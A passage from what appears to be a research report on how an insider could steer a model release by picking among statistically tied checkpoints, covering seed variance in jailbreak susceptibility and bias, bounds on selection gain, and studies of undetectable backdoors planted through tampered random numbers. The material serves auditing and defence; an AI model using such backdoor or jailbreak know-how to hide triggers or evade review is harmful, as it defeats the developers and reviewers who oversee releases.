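Chang and colleagues call the comparison between choosing by generated accuracy and keeping the last checkpoint inconclusive, rather than proof that the two are equal. But the interval for the mathematics runs is narrow enough that a reader who had set a margin of half a point in advance could conclude that the two methods were equivalent on average. They may still differ in individual runs. Choosing by generated accuracy did better in 9 of the 19 configurations and worse in 10, and some of those differences may be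 real.

The data therefore often can't support the claim "We picked it because it was better." To support it, a team needs a lead larger than the paired error, measured on questions that weren't used to make the choice. Few selection memos are likely to include that evidence. In the Paritok example at the start, step 2,200 agreed with the reference model on one more text in 100 than step 2,000 did, which is no evidence that it was better. A reviewer shouldn't treat the missing evidence as a sign of bad faith, since honest teams make the same claim all the time. But the reviewer also shouldn't accept the top score as a full explanation, because luck or an undisclosed preference could have decided the choice.

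The study covers only short fine-tuning runs on a few thousand examples, with models of up to 14 billion weights. Most of the runs trained only a small add-on to the model, and the learning rate fell steadily throughout, which probably helps the last checkpoint. The mathematics analysis also reused completed runs. The results may not apply to reinforcement learning, where a longer run can improve some skills and damage others, as it did for Olmo 3.

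### Several tests and the weights between them

A release usually has to pass many tests, and each additional test tends to shrink the tied set. If five independent tests each removed a fifth of the candidates, only about a third would remain. Real tests overlap, so they would remove fewer. A candidate can also fail by less than one standard error, as when it scores 69% on a 1,000-question test with a pass mark of 70%.

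After the gates, the team has to combine the remaining scores into a ranking, and there are many reasonable ways to do it, which can produce different winners. Miller gives the example of two made-up models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a coding test with 164 questions and by 2.7 points on a multilingual test with 2,500. Dreadnought wins two of the three tests and leads by 1.1 points when the three scores are averaged equally, but pooling all the questions puts Galleon ahead by 0.7. Miller finds that only Galleon's lead in mathematics is statistically significant, partly because the multilingual test contains just 250 different questions, each in ten languages.

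With three candidates, the choice of weights can be decisive. The candidates below have all passed their gates, and the scores are invented.

| Candidate | Coding | Mathematics | Writing | Equal weights | Half on coding | Half on writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 70 | 70 | 71.67 | **72.50** | 71.25 |
| B | 69 | 72 | 75 | 72.00 | 71.25 | **72.75** |
| C | 72 | 73 | 72 | **72.33** | 72.25 | 72.25 |

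In the last two columns, one test counts for half and the other two for a quarter each. C wins with equal weights, a natural choice if the team has no reason to favour one skill. A wins if coding counts for half, which is just as reasonable for a company that sells mainly to programmers. An insider who wants B can argue that writing should count for half because most people use the model for writing. The insider doesn't have to misreport a score or mention the trait that makes B attractive to them.

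The weights also affect which candidates are tied. With a margin of 1 point, all three are tied under equal weights. Putting half the weight on coding removes B from the tie, and putting half on writing removes A. If the team chooses the weights after seeing the scores, whoever proposes them can exclude a rival candidate before the team discusses a tie-break.

Requiring candidates to be within the margin on every test removes the need for weights, but it would leave very few ties. A, B and C differ from one another by 3 to 6 points on coding and by 2 to 5 on writing. An average can hide differences this large. In Knopov and Shvai's image example, the two training methods were almost level overall, but one led by 2.8 points on one set of images and trailed by 1.2 on another. Kaplan found the same problem with behaviour in a preliminary experiment, where fine-tuning small models on harmful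 advice clearly shifted some of their tendencies but not their overall score across seven areas.

More tests also give people more chances to find a favourable result by luck. If a team compares two equally good candidates on ten independent tests, there is about a 22% chance that at least one test will show a significant lead for the candidate a particular engineer prefers. The engineer can then call that test the most important. A reviewer can check for this by recalculating the ranking with other plausible weights, which takes minutes if the team has kept every candidate's score on every test.

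## Measuring how tied candidates behave differently

An insider gains nothing by choosing between tied candidates unless they behave differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that equally accurate models can differ, using 50 copies of an image classifier trained on the same data with different random seeds. On the standard test, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

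They called this problem underspecification. The training data and the ordinary test don't determine how a model behaves elsewhere, because many different models do equally well on both. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, connects underspecification to the "Rashomon effect", the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 term for the existence of many models that fit the data equally well but process it in different ways. D'Amour argues that the problem has grown as models have become more accurate, because the most successful modern models have far more adjustable parameters.

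Later work extends the finding to language models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pretrained 45 small models and added them to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. Accuracy was mostly consistent, and only two of the 50 runs stood out. But agreement between the runs' individual multiple-choice answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These models had no post-training, so the results don't show how much finished assistants differ.

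### Which jailbreaks work, and how often

A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a forbidden request, for example as a role-play, so that the model answers instead of refusing. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, asked whether a second model trained the same way would fall for the same ones. (This is a separate study from the one on checkpoint selection by Chang, Zhang and Wu.)

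They started from a public collection of models with 1 billion weights. It covers 25 data recipes, or ways of collecting, filtering and mixing pretraining text, with three pretraining runs per recipe that differ only in seed. They gave each of the 75 models the same post-training twice, using two seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which made 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and another AI model judged whether each answer was a refusal. A model's profile lists how often it failed to refuse each prompt.

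They then measured how closely the profiles of two models correlate. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even two tests of the same model wouldn't match perfectly. To correct for this, they used

corrected r = r / √(ρ_A × ρ_B)

where r is the measured correlation and ρ is each model's reliability, estimated from how well one half of its answers predicts the other half. If r is 0.80 and both reliabilities are 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.84.

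| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | A prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other | A lead of 10 to 20 points between two attack templates reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

An attack template is a reusable way to disguise many different requests, and "reliably" means at least nine times in ten. Two models from the same pretraining run have nearly the same weaknesses. A model from a second run on the same data has noticeably different ones, and changing the data as well makes little further difference. This ranking of differences held for all 25 data recipes.

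The post-training seed clearly matters more for how often a model fails to refuse, averaged over all the prompts, than it does for the profile. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in this average, the pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are imprecise (the 95% interval for the post-training seed runs from 11% to 37%).

The two results are compatible because a uniform shift doesn't change a correlation. Suppose one model fails on three prompts 10%, 40% and 70% of the time, and another fails on them 15%, 45% and 75% of the time. Their profiles correlate perfectly, yet the second model fails 5 points more often. In the study, a single model's average typically differed from the average for its data recipe by 3.44 points. Splitting that figure by the shares above gives an effect of about 2 points for the post-training seed and a little under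 3 for the pretraining run. This calculation is rough because the shares are corrected for the judge's mistakes and the 3.44 isn't.

Most tied sets probably contain models from one pretraining run, since a second run costs so much. An insider who can afford only new post-training seeds could therefore look for a model on which attacks succeed slightly more or less often, but would struggle to find one with different weak points. Attacks that work on one candidate will probably work on the others from the same run, although the best attack template was the same in only 67% of pairs with different post-training seeds. The release team still has to measure the average attack success rate for every candidate. If someone adds an older pretrained model to the pool, the team should test its weak points from scratch, because the best template carried over to another pretraining run only 27% of the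 time.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues also pretrained one model twice more from its original seed. The new models correlated with those from the original run at about 0.84, much closer to the 0.81 for a different seed than to the 0.98 for models from the same run. Small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic can apparently change the result. So, as with reinforcement learning, recording the seed isn't enough to recreate a model.

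The profiles are distinctive enough to identify the run that a model came from. For each of the 75 runs, Chang, Kuo and colleagues took one post-trained model as the reference and tried to match the other one to it. They matched all 75 using all the prompts, and succeeded 98% of the time using 50 prompts drawn at random. Identifying the data recipe of a run missing from the reference set was much harder, with 24 correct out of 50. An auditor could use this method to check which run a released model came from, but it wouldn't separate two candidates from the same run, and it was tested only on models that differed in post-training seed, not on models with different post-training.

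The main limitation is model size. The gap in correlation between models that share a run and models that share only data was 0.20 at 150 million weights, 0.21 at 300 million and 0.17 at 1 billion, and nobody knows what it would be in a frontier model. The post-training also left out reinforcement learning. The AI judge missed many refusals, and put the average failure rate at 53% when an audit suggested 28%. To check that the judge hadn't created the pattern, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers by hand. The gap on those answers was 0.16 with their labels and 0.20 with the judge's, so it seems real but may be somewhat smaller than the judge's labels suggest.

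### Training randomness and sampling randomness

A model's behaviour varies by chance for two reasons. Training randomness, such as the order of the examples, produces different weights. An insider can exploit these differences because they stay in whichever model the company releases. Sampling randomness occurs because the model chooses each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely word. Sampling randomness is no use to an insider, since a candidate that looked biased only because of unlucky answers will look ordinary when someone repeats the test.

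In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on two sets of harmless instructions. They used five seeds for each combination of model and instruction set, saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each checkpoint fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% or 82% of them, depending on the seed.

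Random variation in the answers probably explains part of the 9-point spread, since it is the widest among 20 combinations of model, data and training length and was measured at a temperature of 0.7. Fraser and colleagues also tested at temperature 0, where they attribute any remaining variation to the training seed alone.

Some noise remains even at temperature 0. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) kept the weights fixed and varied only the sampling. Four open models answered each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five sampling seeds. An AI judge labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. At temperature 0, it still changed for 5% to 12%, which Larsen attributes to hardware arithmetic and mistakes by the judge.

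The unstable answers were concentrated on borderline requests. In one model, 89% of the 112 copyright-related requests had unstable labels, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A question about which of two similar products to buy is probably borderline in the same way, so a single answer would be weak evidence of a preference.

A team can estimate the effect of training by subtracting the sampling noise:

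real variance ≈ variance of the candidates' scores − variance from sampling

Suppose four candidates recommend a certain supplier in 20%, 24%, 25% and 31% of their answers. The variance of these scores is 20.7, which is a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If repeating the test on one candidate gives scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, sampling accounts for a variance of 9. The remaining 11.7 is the estimated variance between the candidates' true rates, a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. Four candidates give only a very rough estimate of this spread, and collecting more answers from the same four won't fix that, because it only reduces the sampling noise.

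### Ties that break after more training

Two models can also match at one stage and then respond differently to the next. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly pretrained model with 1 billion weights. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, about 1% as much text as the model had already seen. Each copy's text came from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics, or text that describes harmful requests and criticises unsafe replies. After the same fine-tuning, all six were within about a point of one another on refusals, instruction-following and general ability.

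The next stage, preference tuning for helpfulness, was again the same for every copy. As a side effect, it lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 32.2 points in the copy that had last seen web pages and by 24.0 points in the copy that had last seen safety text. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach both copies arithmetic. The copies learned it equally well, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and by 6.1 points in the safety copy.

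These copies differed in their data, so the experiment doesn't measure how much difference chance alone can cause. It does show that a trait measured midway through training may have changed by release. The Olmo team chose between candidates at several stages, as other developers probably do, and a choice between two seemingly equal mid-training models could affect the finished assistant in ways that no test at the time would reveal. An insider would have difficulty exploiting this, because they would have to run the later stages on both models to learn which one to favour. But a release team should measure traits on the final weights. Two candidates that match at release may also behave differently after a customer fine-tunes them.

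The effect shrinks as the proportion of late text falls. On the full set of test questions, the gap between the two copies was 9.1 points when the late text was 1% of the earlier pretraining. The gap was 3.0 points at 0.1%, though that estimate is uncertain, and about 0.5 points at roughly 0.01%. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than better judgement about harm.

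### Stereotypes, politics and brands

Refusals are easy to count, but they are an imperfect stand-in for the traits an insider might care about, because many developers have release gates for refusals and post-training teaches them directly. Biases are closer to those traits.

In the same 2020 study, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of BERT (an early Google language model) with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", did the same for other professions, and compared the results with the actual share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, and a model's accuracy poorly predicted its correlation.

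Some of that spread could be measurement error. Van der Wal and colleagues also saw gender-bias scores vary a lot between seeds, and suspect that the benchmarks were too small or badly written to be reliable. But D'Amour and colleagues also tested models on working out whom a pronoun refers to. On this task, models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy tended to have similar gender correlations, which random error wouldn't produce.

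Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested 32 cognitive biases, such as a tendency to choose a higher number after seeing a high one. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 11 billion weights, using three random seeds each. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than knowledge test scores did, and for some biases the score was near zero with one seed and much higher with another.

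They also swapped the two models' fine-tuning data, and found that the resulting models resembled models with the same pretraining more than models with the same fine-tuning data. They saw the same pattern in outside developers' fine-tuned versions of two other models. However, their own runs trained only a small add-on to each model and used only three seeds.

Most of the available evidence on political lean compares different models. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that larger models leaned further left on its scale, with average scores of 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion weights, 14% for those with 32 billion and 22% for larger ones. These scores don't show how much two versions of one model differ. Published measurements of political lean across training seeds seem to be rare, if any exist. None of the seed studies described here tested whether a model favours a company's products. Lu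 and colleagues tested persona, values and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but on models that differed in their data.

Such traits may vary more or less than refusals do. Post-training gives a model many examples of refusing and probably very few of choosing between accounting packages, so a product preference might drift more from seed to seed. Or it might come almost entirely from the pretraining text and barely change among candidates from the same run. Itzhak and colleagues' results point towards the second possibility, but they concern cognitive biases, which may not behave like brand preferences.

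A laboratory could find out fairly cheaply. Ten preference-tuning runs with different seeds would cost about $23,000 at the rough price given earlier for a model of Olmo 3's size, plus the cost of testing.

### A procedure for testing the tied set

A release team can measure traits without settling that question first. The following steps combine methods from these studies.

1. Fix the files and settings. Test the final weights of each candidate, identified by checksum, with the instructions and temperature that customers will get.
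2. Write the list of traits before anyone sees results. For each one, ask who would benefit if the model leaned that way. Obvious candidates are the developer's own products, its suppliers and investors, its rivals, political parties, governments and named executives. People outside the training team should add their own.
3. Write matched prompts that differ only in the name of the company, party or person, and vary the order in which the options appear. The trait is the difference between the model's responses to the two versions. Itzhak and colleagues scored biases in a similar way, by comparing a neutral prompt with one that contained the element that might cause the bias.
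4. Collect several answers to every prompt from every candidate. Chang, Kuo and colleagues collected 20, while Larsen recommends one at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more above that. Test one candidate twice to measure the noise.
5. If an AI model grades the answers, have people label a sample from each candidate without knowing which one wrote them.
6. Compare the candidates on individual prompts as well as on average, and subtract the sampling noise. Include siblings that failed a gate or scored outside the margin, because a quirk is visible only by comparison with siblings.

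The amount of testing is manageable. Comparing five candidates on ten traits, with 200 matched pairs of prompts per trait and ten answers per prompt, takes 200,000 answers. At 500 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens, that costs about $1,000, excluding grading.

Some differences will appear by chance. Five candidates form ten pairs, so testing every pair on ten traits gives 100 comparisons. About five of these would look significant at the 5% level even if all the candidates were identical. The team should retest any candidate that stands out, using new prompts written for the same trait.

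The procedure can find only the traits that someone thought to test. An insider who has privately tested the candidates for a preference among hospital equipment suppliers knows which one to argue for, while the team's results contain nothing about that preference.

The team can reduce this blind spot by giving every candidate a large, varied set of real user requests and reading the answers on which the candidates disagree most. This works without anyone naming a trait in advance. D'Amour and colleagues did something similar with the 20 fine-tuned versions of one BERT copy, using a statistical method that finds the main ways members of a group differ. At its extremes, the largest difference was in how the models linked gender with professions. But the test sentences already mentioned men, women and professions, and the method can't reveal a difference on a subject the prompts don't cover.

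Rare subjects are therefore the hardest to cover. If one request in 10,000 concerns hospital equipment, a random sample of 5,000 requests has about a 39% chance of including at least one such request. One would be far too few to reveal a lean of several points.

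## Estimating how far selection can push a trait

No test of the tied set covers every trait, so a reviewer will often have to judge a choice without knowing which trait the chooser might have wanted. The reviewer can still put a rough upper limit on what selection could have achieved, based mainly on the number of candidates and how much honest candidates differ. The calculation for traits that every candidate has to some degree, such as how often it recommends a certain supplier, differs from the one for quirks that a candidate either has or lacks.

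### The best of N candidates

Suppose N honest candidates vary independently on a trait, and their values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An insider who knows every value exactly picks the highest one.

The highest value lies below some level only if all N values do. Write Φ(z) for the chance that one candidate falls below the level z standard deviations above average. The chance that all N fall below it is then Φ(z)ᴺ. This determines how the highest value varies from pool to pool, and its average is

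expected gain = σ × e(N), where e(N) = ∫ z × N × φ(z) × Φ(z)ᴺ⁻¹ dz

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. For two candidates, e(N) is 1/√π, or about 0.56, and a computer can evaluate it for larger pools. The figures below are in standard deviations above the average honest candidate.

| Candidates | Average position of the best one | Level it stays below in 95% of pools | Highest possible average if the trait doesn't follow a bell curve |
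|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.32 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.57 | 2.06 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.80 | 3.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.28 | 7.02 |

Changing the post-training seed produced a spread of roughly 2 points in average jailbreak rates in the small models described earlier. With that spread, the highest-scoring of 20 candidates on the trait would be about 1.87 × 2, or 3.7 points, above average. If honest candidates recommend a supplier in 25% of their answers on average, the insider's pick will do so in about 29%. A team that ignored the trait when choosing would release a model at least that far above average about 3% of the time.

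The 3.7-point figure is an average, and many pools will contain a candidate that exceeds it. A reviewer who wants an upper limit should use the 95% column, which gives 5.6 points.

The last column doesn't assume a bell curve. Its upper limit on the average gain is σ × (N − 1) / √(2N − 1), a formula that *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) traces to work from 1954. The average gain reaches this limit only when most candidates are slightly below average and a few are far above it. A reviewer who can measure only a handful of siblings can't rule out that pattern, so the cautious figure for 20 candidates is an average gain of 6.1 points.

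Viakhirev and colleagues also prove that if the 20 candidates are independent and have equal spreads but don't all follow the same distribution, the limit is 3.08 standard deviations. If the reviewer knows only that no two candidates are negatively correlated, the limit rises to 4.25. They studied errors in test scores, but the inequalities hold for any quantity that varies in the same way.

### Measurement error and similar candidates

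An insider has to measure the trait before choosing, and the measurements contain noise. Reliability, r, is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between candidates. Noise widens the spread of the measured scores to σ / √r, so the winner appears to lead by e(N) × σ / √r. On average only a fraction r of that lead is real, which leaves

real gain = √r × e(N) × σ

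With a reliability (r) of 0.5, the best of 20 candidates scores about 5.3 points above average, but its true lead is about 2.6 points. Its measured lead should therefore shrink by about half in a retest on fresh prompts. The insider can raise r by collecting more answers, so a reviewer who doesn't know how much private testing was done should assume r = 1.

If a reviewer tests sibling checkpoints on different prompts, the same noise may lead them to accuse whichever one was luckiest. Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight configurations of one open model, which differed in temperature and prompt style, using 64 questions from a broad knowledge test. The winner's score overstated the best configuration's true accuracy by an average of 18.9 points when each configuration got its own 8 questions, and by 3.1 points when all eight answered the same 64.

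Candidates also resemble one another, which reduces what a chooser can gain. Suppose every pair of candidates has correlation ρ on the trait. Each candidate's distance from average then splits into a part that all of them share and a part of its own:

distance = σ × (√ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × Eᵢ)

C is the same for every candidate, so choosing can't change it. Only the Eᵢ differ, and the expected gain becomes

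expected gain = √(1 − ρ) × e(N) × σ

With 20 candidates and a spread of 2 points, the expected gain falls from 3.7 points at ρ = 0 to 2.6 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.2 at ρ = 0.9. For normally distributed traits, positive correlation between candidates can only lower the expected gain, so a reviewer who doesn't know ρ can set it to zero without underestimating that gain.

The relevant ρ in this formula is about 0.81, because the data recipe and the pretraining run together account for 81% of the variance in the average failure rate, and models from one run share both. Chang, Kuo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.984 between models from one pretraining run, but that figure concerns which prompts break a model, not how often it fails. Using it here would wrongly cut the 3.7 points to less than half a point.

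Even ρ = 0.81 should be used only with the spread across all their models, roughly 4.8 points. Multiplying that by √0.19 gives the spread among siblings, 2.1 points. If the reviewer measured the spread among siblings directly, that figure already reflects their resemblance, and applying √(1 − ρ) would count it twice. The estimated gain from picking the best of 20 would then be 1.7 points instead of the correct 3.9.

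Candidates in real pools are usually less independent than this. Twenty candidates might be five neighbouring checkpoints from each of four seeds. If neighbouring checkpoints behaved identically, the insider would effectively have four candidates, and the expected gain would be about 2.1 points. The true figure lies between that and 3.7.

### Quirks that a candidate either has or lacks

Some quirks are either present or absent, so selection has no average to shift. For example, one candidate might insert a link to a particular website whenever it writes a certain kind of code, while the others never do. Let p be the probability that honest training produces the quirk in any one candidate.

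An insider who only chooses can't ship the quirk unless some candidate has it. One candidate lacks it with probability 1 − p, and N independent candidates all lack it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. So

chance of shipping the quirk ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ Np

The last step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the candidates are independent. *Bounding the Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2013) uses this fact in its first theorem. *Allocating Variance to Maximize Expectation* (2025) gives both this bound and the formula for independent candidates, and its argument implies that correlation can raise the chance to at most about 1.6 times what the independent formula gives.

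| How often honest training produces the quirk | 5 candidates | 20 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 18% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.002% | 0.01% |

Responding to a specific secret trigger is a far rarer trait than the one in the bottom row. Suppose an insider wants a model that recommends their product whenever it sees a particular ten-letter string, which they have already shared with an accomplice. There are about 141 trillion such strings. Even if every honestly trained model responded in the desired way to a thousand of them, a hundred candidates would give the insider less than a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a model that responds to the chosen string.

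The insider could instead look for a string that already works on one of the candidates. But anyone with enough access can attack a finished model this way, whichever checkpoint the company releases.

So selection amplifies common tendencies but cannot create rare ones. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, studied the same mathematics in another setting, where a system generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one that scores best. In their simplest example, a model gives the better of two answers half the time. Keeping the best of n answers leaves a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of getting the worse one, so with 20 tries the better answer is almost certain. Increasing n cannot produce an answer that the model never gives.

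Beirami and colleagues also corrected a formula, ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, that other researchers had been using as an exact measure of how far this kind of selection moves a model from its starting point. They proved that it is only an upper limit on that distance, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely an outcome is with selection than without. For n = 20, the limit is about 2.05.

A released model's traits alone therefore give limited evidence that anyone picked it. With 20 candidates, a given trait is at most 20 times as likely under picking as under an honest random choice, and typically no more than about 8 times as likely. Planting a trait has no such cap. If an honest model has a quirk with probability 1 in 1,000, someone picking from 20 candidates can ship a model with that quirk at most 2% of the time, while someone who can doctor a model may manage it nearly every time.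 So a very rare quirk in a released model is much stronger evidence of planting than of picking.

In practice, p is hard to measure. If a team tests 60 siblings and finds the quirk in none of them, it can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 5%. That leaves an insider with 20 candidates up to a 64% chance of having at least one with the quirk. Showing that p is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 siblings, more than any team will train. For rare quirks, a claim that p is low has to rest on an argument, such as the count of ten-letter strings, and a reviewer should ask to see it.

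The formula also assumes that the insider wants one particular quirk. An insider who would accept any of ten unrelated quirks, each with p = 1%, has 200 chances in a pool of 20 candidates, which raises the limit from 18% to 87%. An employee willing to sell whatever bias turns up therefore has many more options than someone working for a single outside company.

### Pools that break the assumptions

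Both calculations assume that every candidate came from honest training, and a single doctored candidate makes them useless. If an insider plants a variant that leans 30 points towards a supplier, they only have to get it into the tied set and argue for releasing it. The spread among the other candidates doesn't show how far the planted one leans.

A reviewer can't count on spotting the doctored candidate by inspecting its weights. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) added hidden triggers to ordinary image classifiers. They proved that no efficient algorithm can tell the altered model from a clean reference model, assuming that a well-studied statistical problem is as hard as researchers believe. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing.

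This is less alarming for a release decision for two reasons. The clean reference in the proof is the original model with random noise added to its weights, so a developer who kept the original file could still see that the weights have changed. The doctored classifiers also lost between 1.5 and about 8 points of accuracy, which would put most of them outside a 1-point margin. Relying on that loss would be unwise, though, because a later method might avoid it.

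Mixing checkpoints can push a trait further than choosing between them. Suppose model A recommends a supplier in 22% of answers and model B in 28%, and the rate changes linearly with α, the weight on B. For α between 0 and 1, the usual range, the rate stays between 22% and 28%, so mixing raises it no further than picking B would. At α = 2, the rate would reach 34%.

Traits also need not change in proportion when models are merged. The Olmo team's merged mid-training model beat both of its parents at mathematics, and a merged model could similarly exceed both parents on a trait.

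Counting every mixture as a candidate gives an upper limit on the effect of selection, but probably a loose one. If the trait follows a bell curve with the same spread σ for every candidate, the expected best of N candidates is at most σ × √(2 ln N) above the mean, however the candidates correlate. For the 15,930 mixtures in the earlier example, that limit is 4.4 standard deviations, or 8.8 points if the spread is 2. The expected best of the sixty original models is about 4.6 points. The expected best of the mixtures is probably closer to 4.6 than to 8.8 because neighbouring mixtures are so alike, but that is a guess about how models behave. Neither number is a limit if someone tuned α while watching the trait and α could go outside the range from 0 to 1.

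Cheap runs, by contrast, increase N without changing the formulas. For a trait that every candidate has to some degree, a larger N has a surprisingly small effect. Going from 20 candidates to 1,000 raises the expected best from 1.87 to 3.24 standard deviations, or from 3.7 to 6.5 points. At the rough price given earlier for a preference-tuning run, the cost rises from $46,000 to $2.3 million.

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern while looking for fairer models. US law can make a firm liable if it ignores a less discriminatory way to meet its business goals. A firm can look for one by retraining a model repeatedly with different random choices and keeping the version that treats groups most equally. Critics have objected that such a search never ends, so Hays and colleagues designed a stopping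 rule. It gives a high-probability upper limit on the gain from training one more model, without assuming that results follow a bell curve.

On public credit and housing data, the gain from each extra model had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points gives a similar result, with the 61st candidate adding about a hundredth of a point.

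A release team could also use the method to estimate what an insider would gain from secretly training more siblings. It would apply only to repeated runs of one fixed procedure, and Hays and colleagues tested it on much simpler models than language models. An insider who also changes the data or the reward weights draws from a different distribution, which shifts the average result as well as the best one.

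Extra runs matter much more for rare quirks, because while Np is small the chance of finding one grows almost in proportion to N. A quirk with p = 1 in 1,000 turns up in a pool of 20 about 2% of the time and in a pool of 1,000 about 63% of the time. A thousand training runs would probably be hard to hide from colleagues. Checkpoints saved during a single run need no extra training and are easy to hide, but they will mostly share the quirk or mostly lack it.

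Repeated selection can move a trait further than a single selection from a large pool. Suppose a company builds each release by further training the previous one, and each time an insider picks the candidate out of 20 that leans furthest in the direction they want. If each new model keeps all of the previous model's lean, ten releases move the trait by about 37 points. That is more than 18 standard deviations, further than selection from any single pool of realistic size would move it. Without selection, chance alone would typically move the trait about 6 points in either direction over the same ten releases.

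The result depends heavily on how much of a lean survives from one release to the next. If half survives, the total levels off at about 7.5 points. If every release starts from a fresh pretraining run that nobody selected for the trait, little will carry over unless the company uses the old model's answers as training data for the new one. Nobody appears to have measured how much of a small product preference survives in either case.

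Repeating the selection over several releases also makes a rare quirk more likely to appear among the candidates. If p = 1 in 1,000 and each release has 20 candidates, the chance that at least one candidate across ten releases has the quirk is about 18%.

A reviewer who looks at one release at a time would find each change in the trait unremarkable. Comparing several releases would show whether the trait keeps moving in the same direction, although a legitimate change in the training data could also cause a steady drift.

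### Tampering with the random numbers

Everything above assumes that the seeds are random, so the insider can choose among outcomes but can't design them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines the case without that assumption, and its result is the theoretical extreme.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a hypothetical bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company could hide a backdoor that reverses any decision when the application is changed slightly, for instance in the last few digits of the amount requested. It could then sell this service to applicants.

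The result that matters here concerns a simple type of model, which uses random features:

output = sign of Σ wᵢ × cos(2π × (gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The input is x. The numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed, while training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest company runs exactly this algorithm on exactly the data it received, but replaces the random numbers with ones that look random yet contain a hidden pattern.

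Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can tell the doctored model from a normally trained one, even with access to the model's weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption. They gave a similar construction for a more common type of network with one hidden layer, based on a different hard problem.

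This result doesn't contradict the bound 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which applies to choosing among honest draws. Here the company makes a draw that honest training would practically never produce, and the company's probability of success doesn't depend on N. This report counts that as planting, done through the random number generator.

Goldwasser and colleagues studied a narrow setting. They left open whether their random-feature backdoors would survive training in a typical deep network, which starts from random weights and changes them over many steps. The backdoor also has a practical weakness, because anyone who sees one doctored input next to the original can work out the key and use it on any other input.

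*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports another weakness: an outsider without the key can efficiently find even stronger ways to fool the cosine model than the backdoor provides. The model would be insecure anyway, so the key gives its owner no special power.

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the idea to networks with many layers, again changing only how the random numbers for the first layer are generated. Their version is harder to detect in principle, because even a detector with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing. That advantage shrinks as the first layer compresses the input more.

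The conditions are still strict. The first layer has to stay random and frozen during training, and the later layers must never greatly enlarge or shrink differences between their inputs. Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions, because training normally updates every layer. The backdoor is also more limited, letting its owner find two very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical. The researchers tried it on a small model for images of clothing and describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

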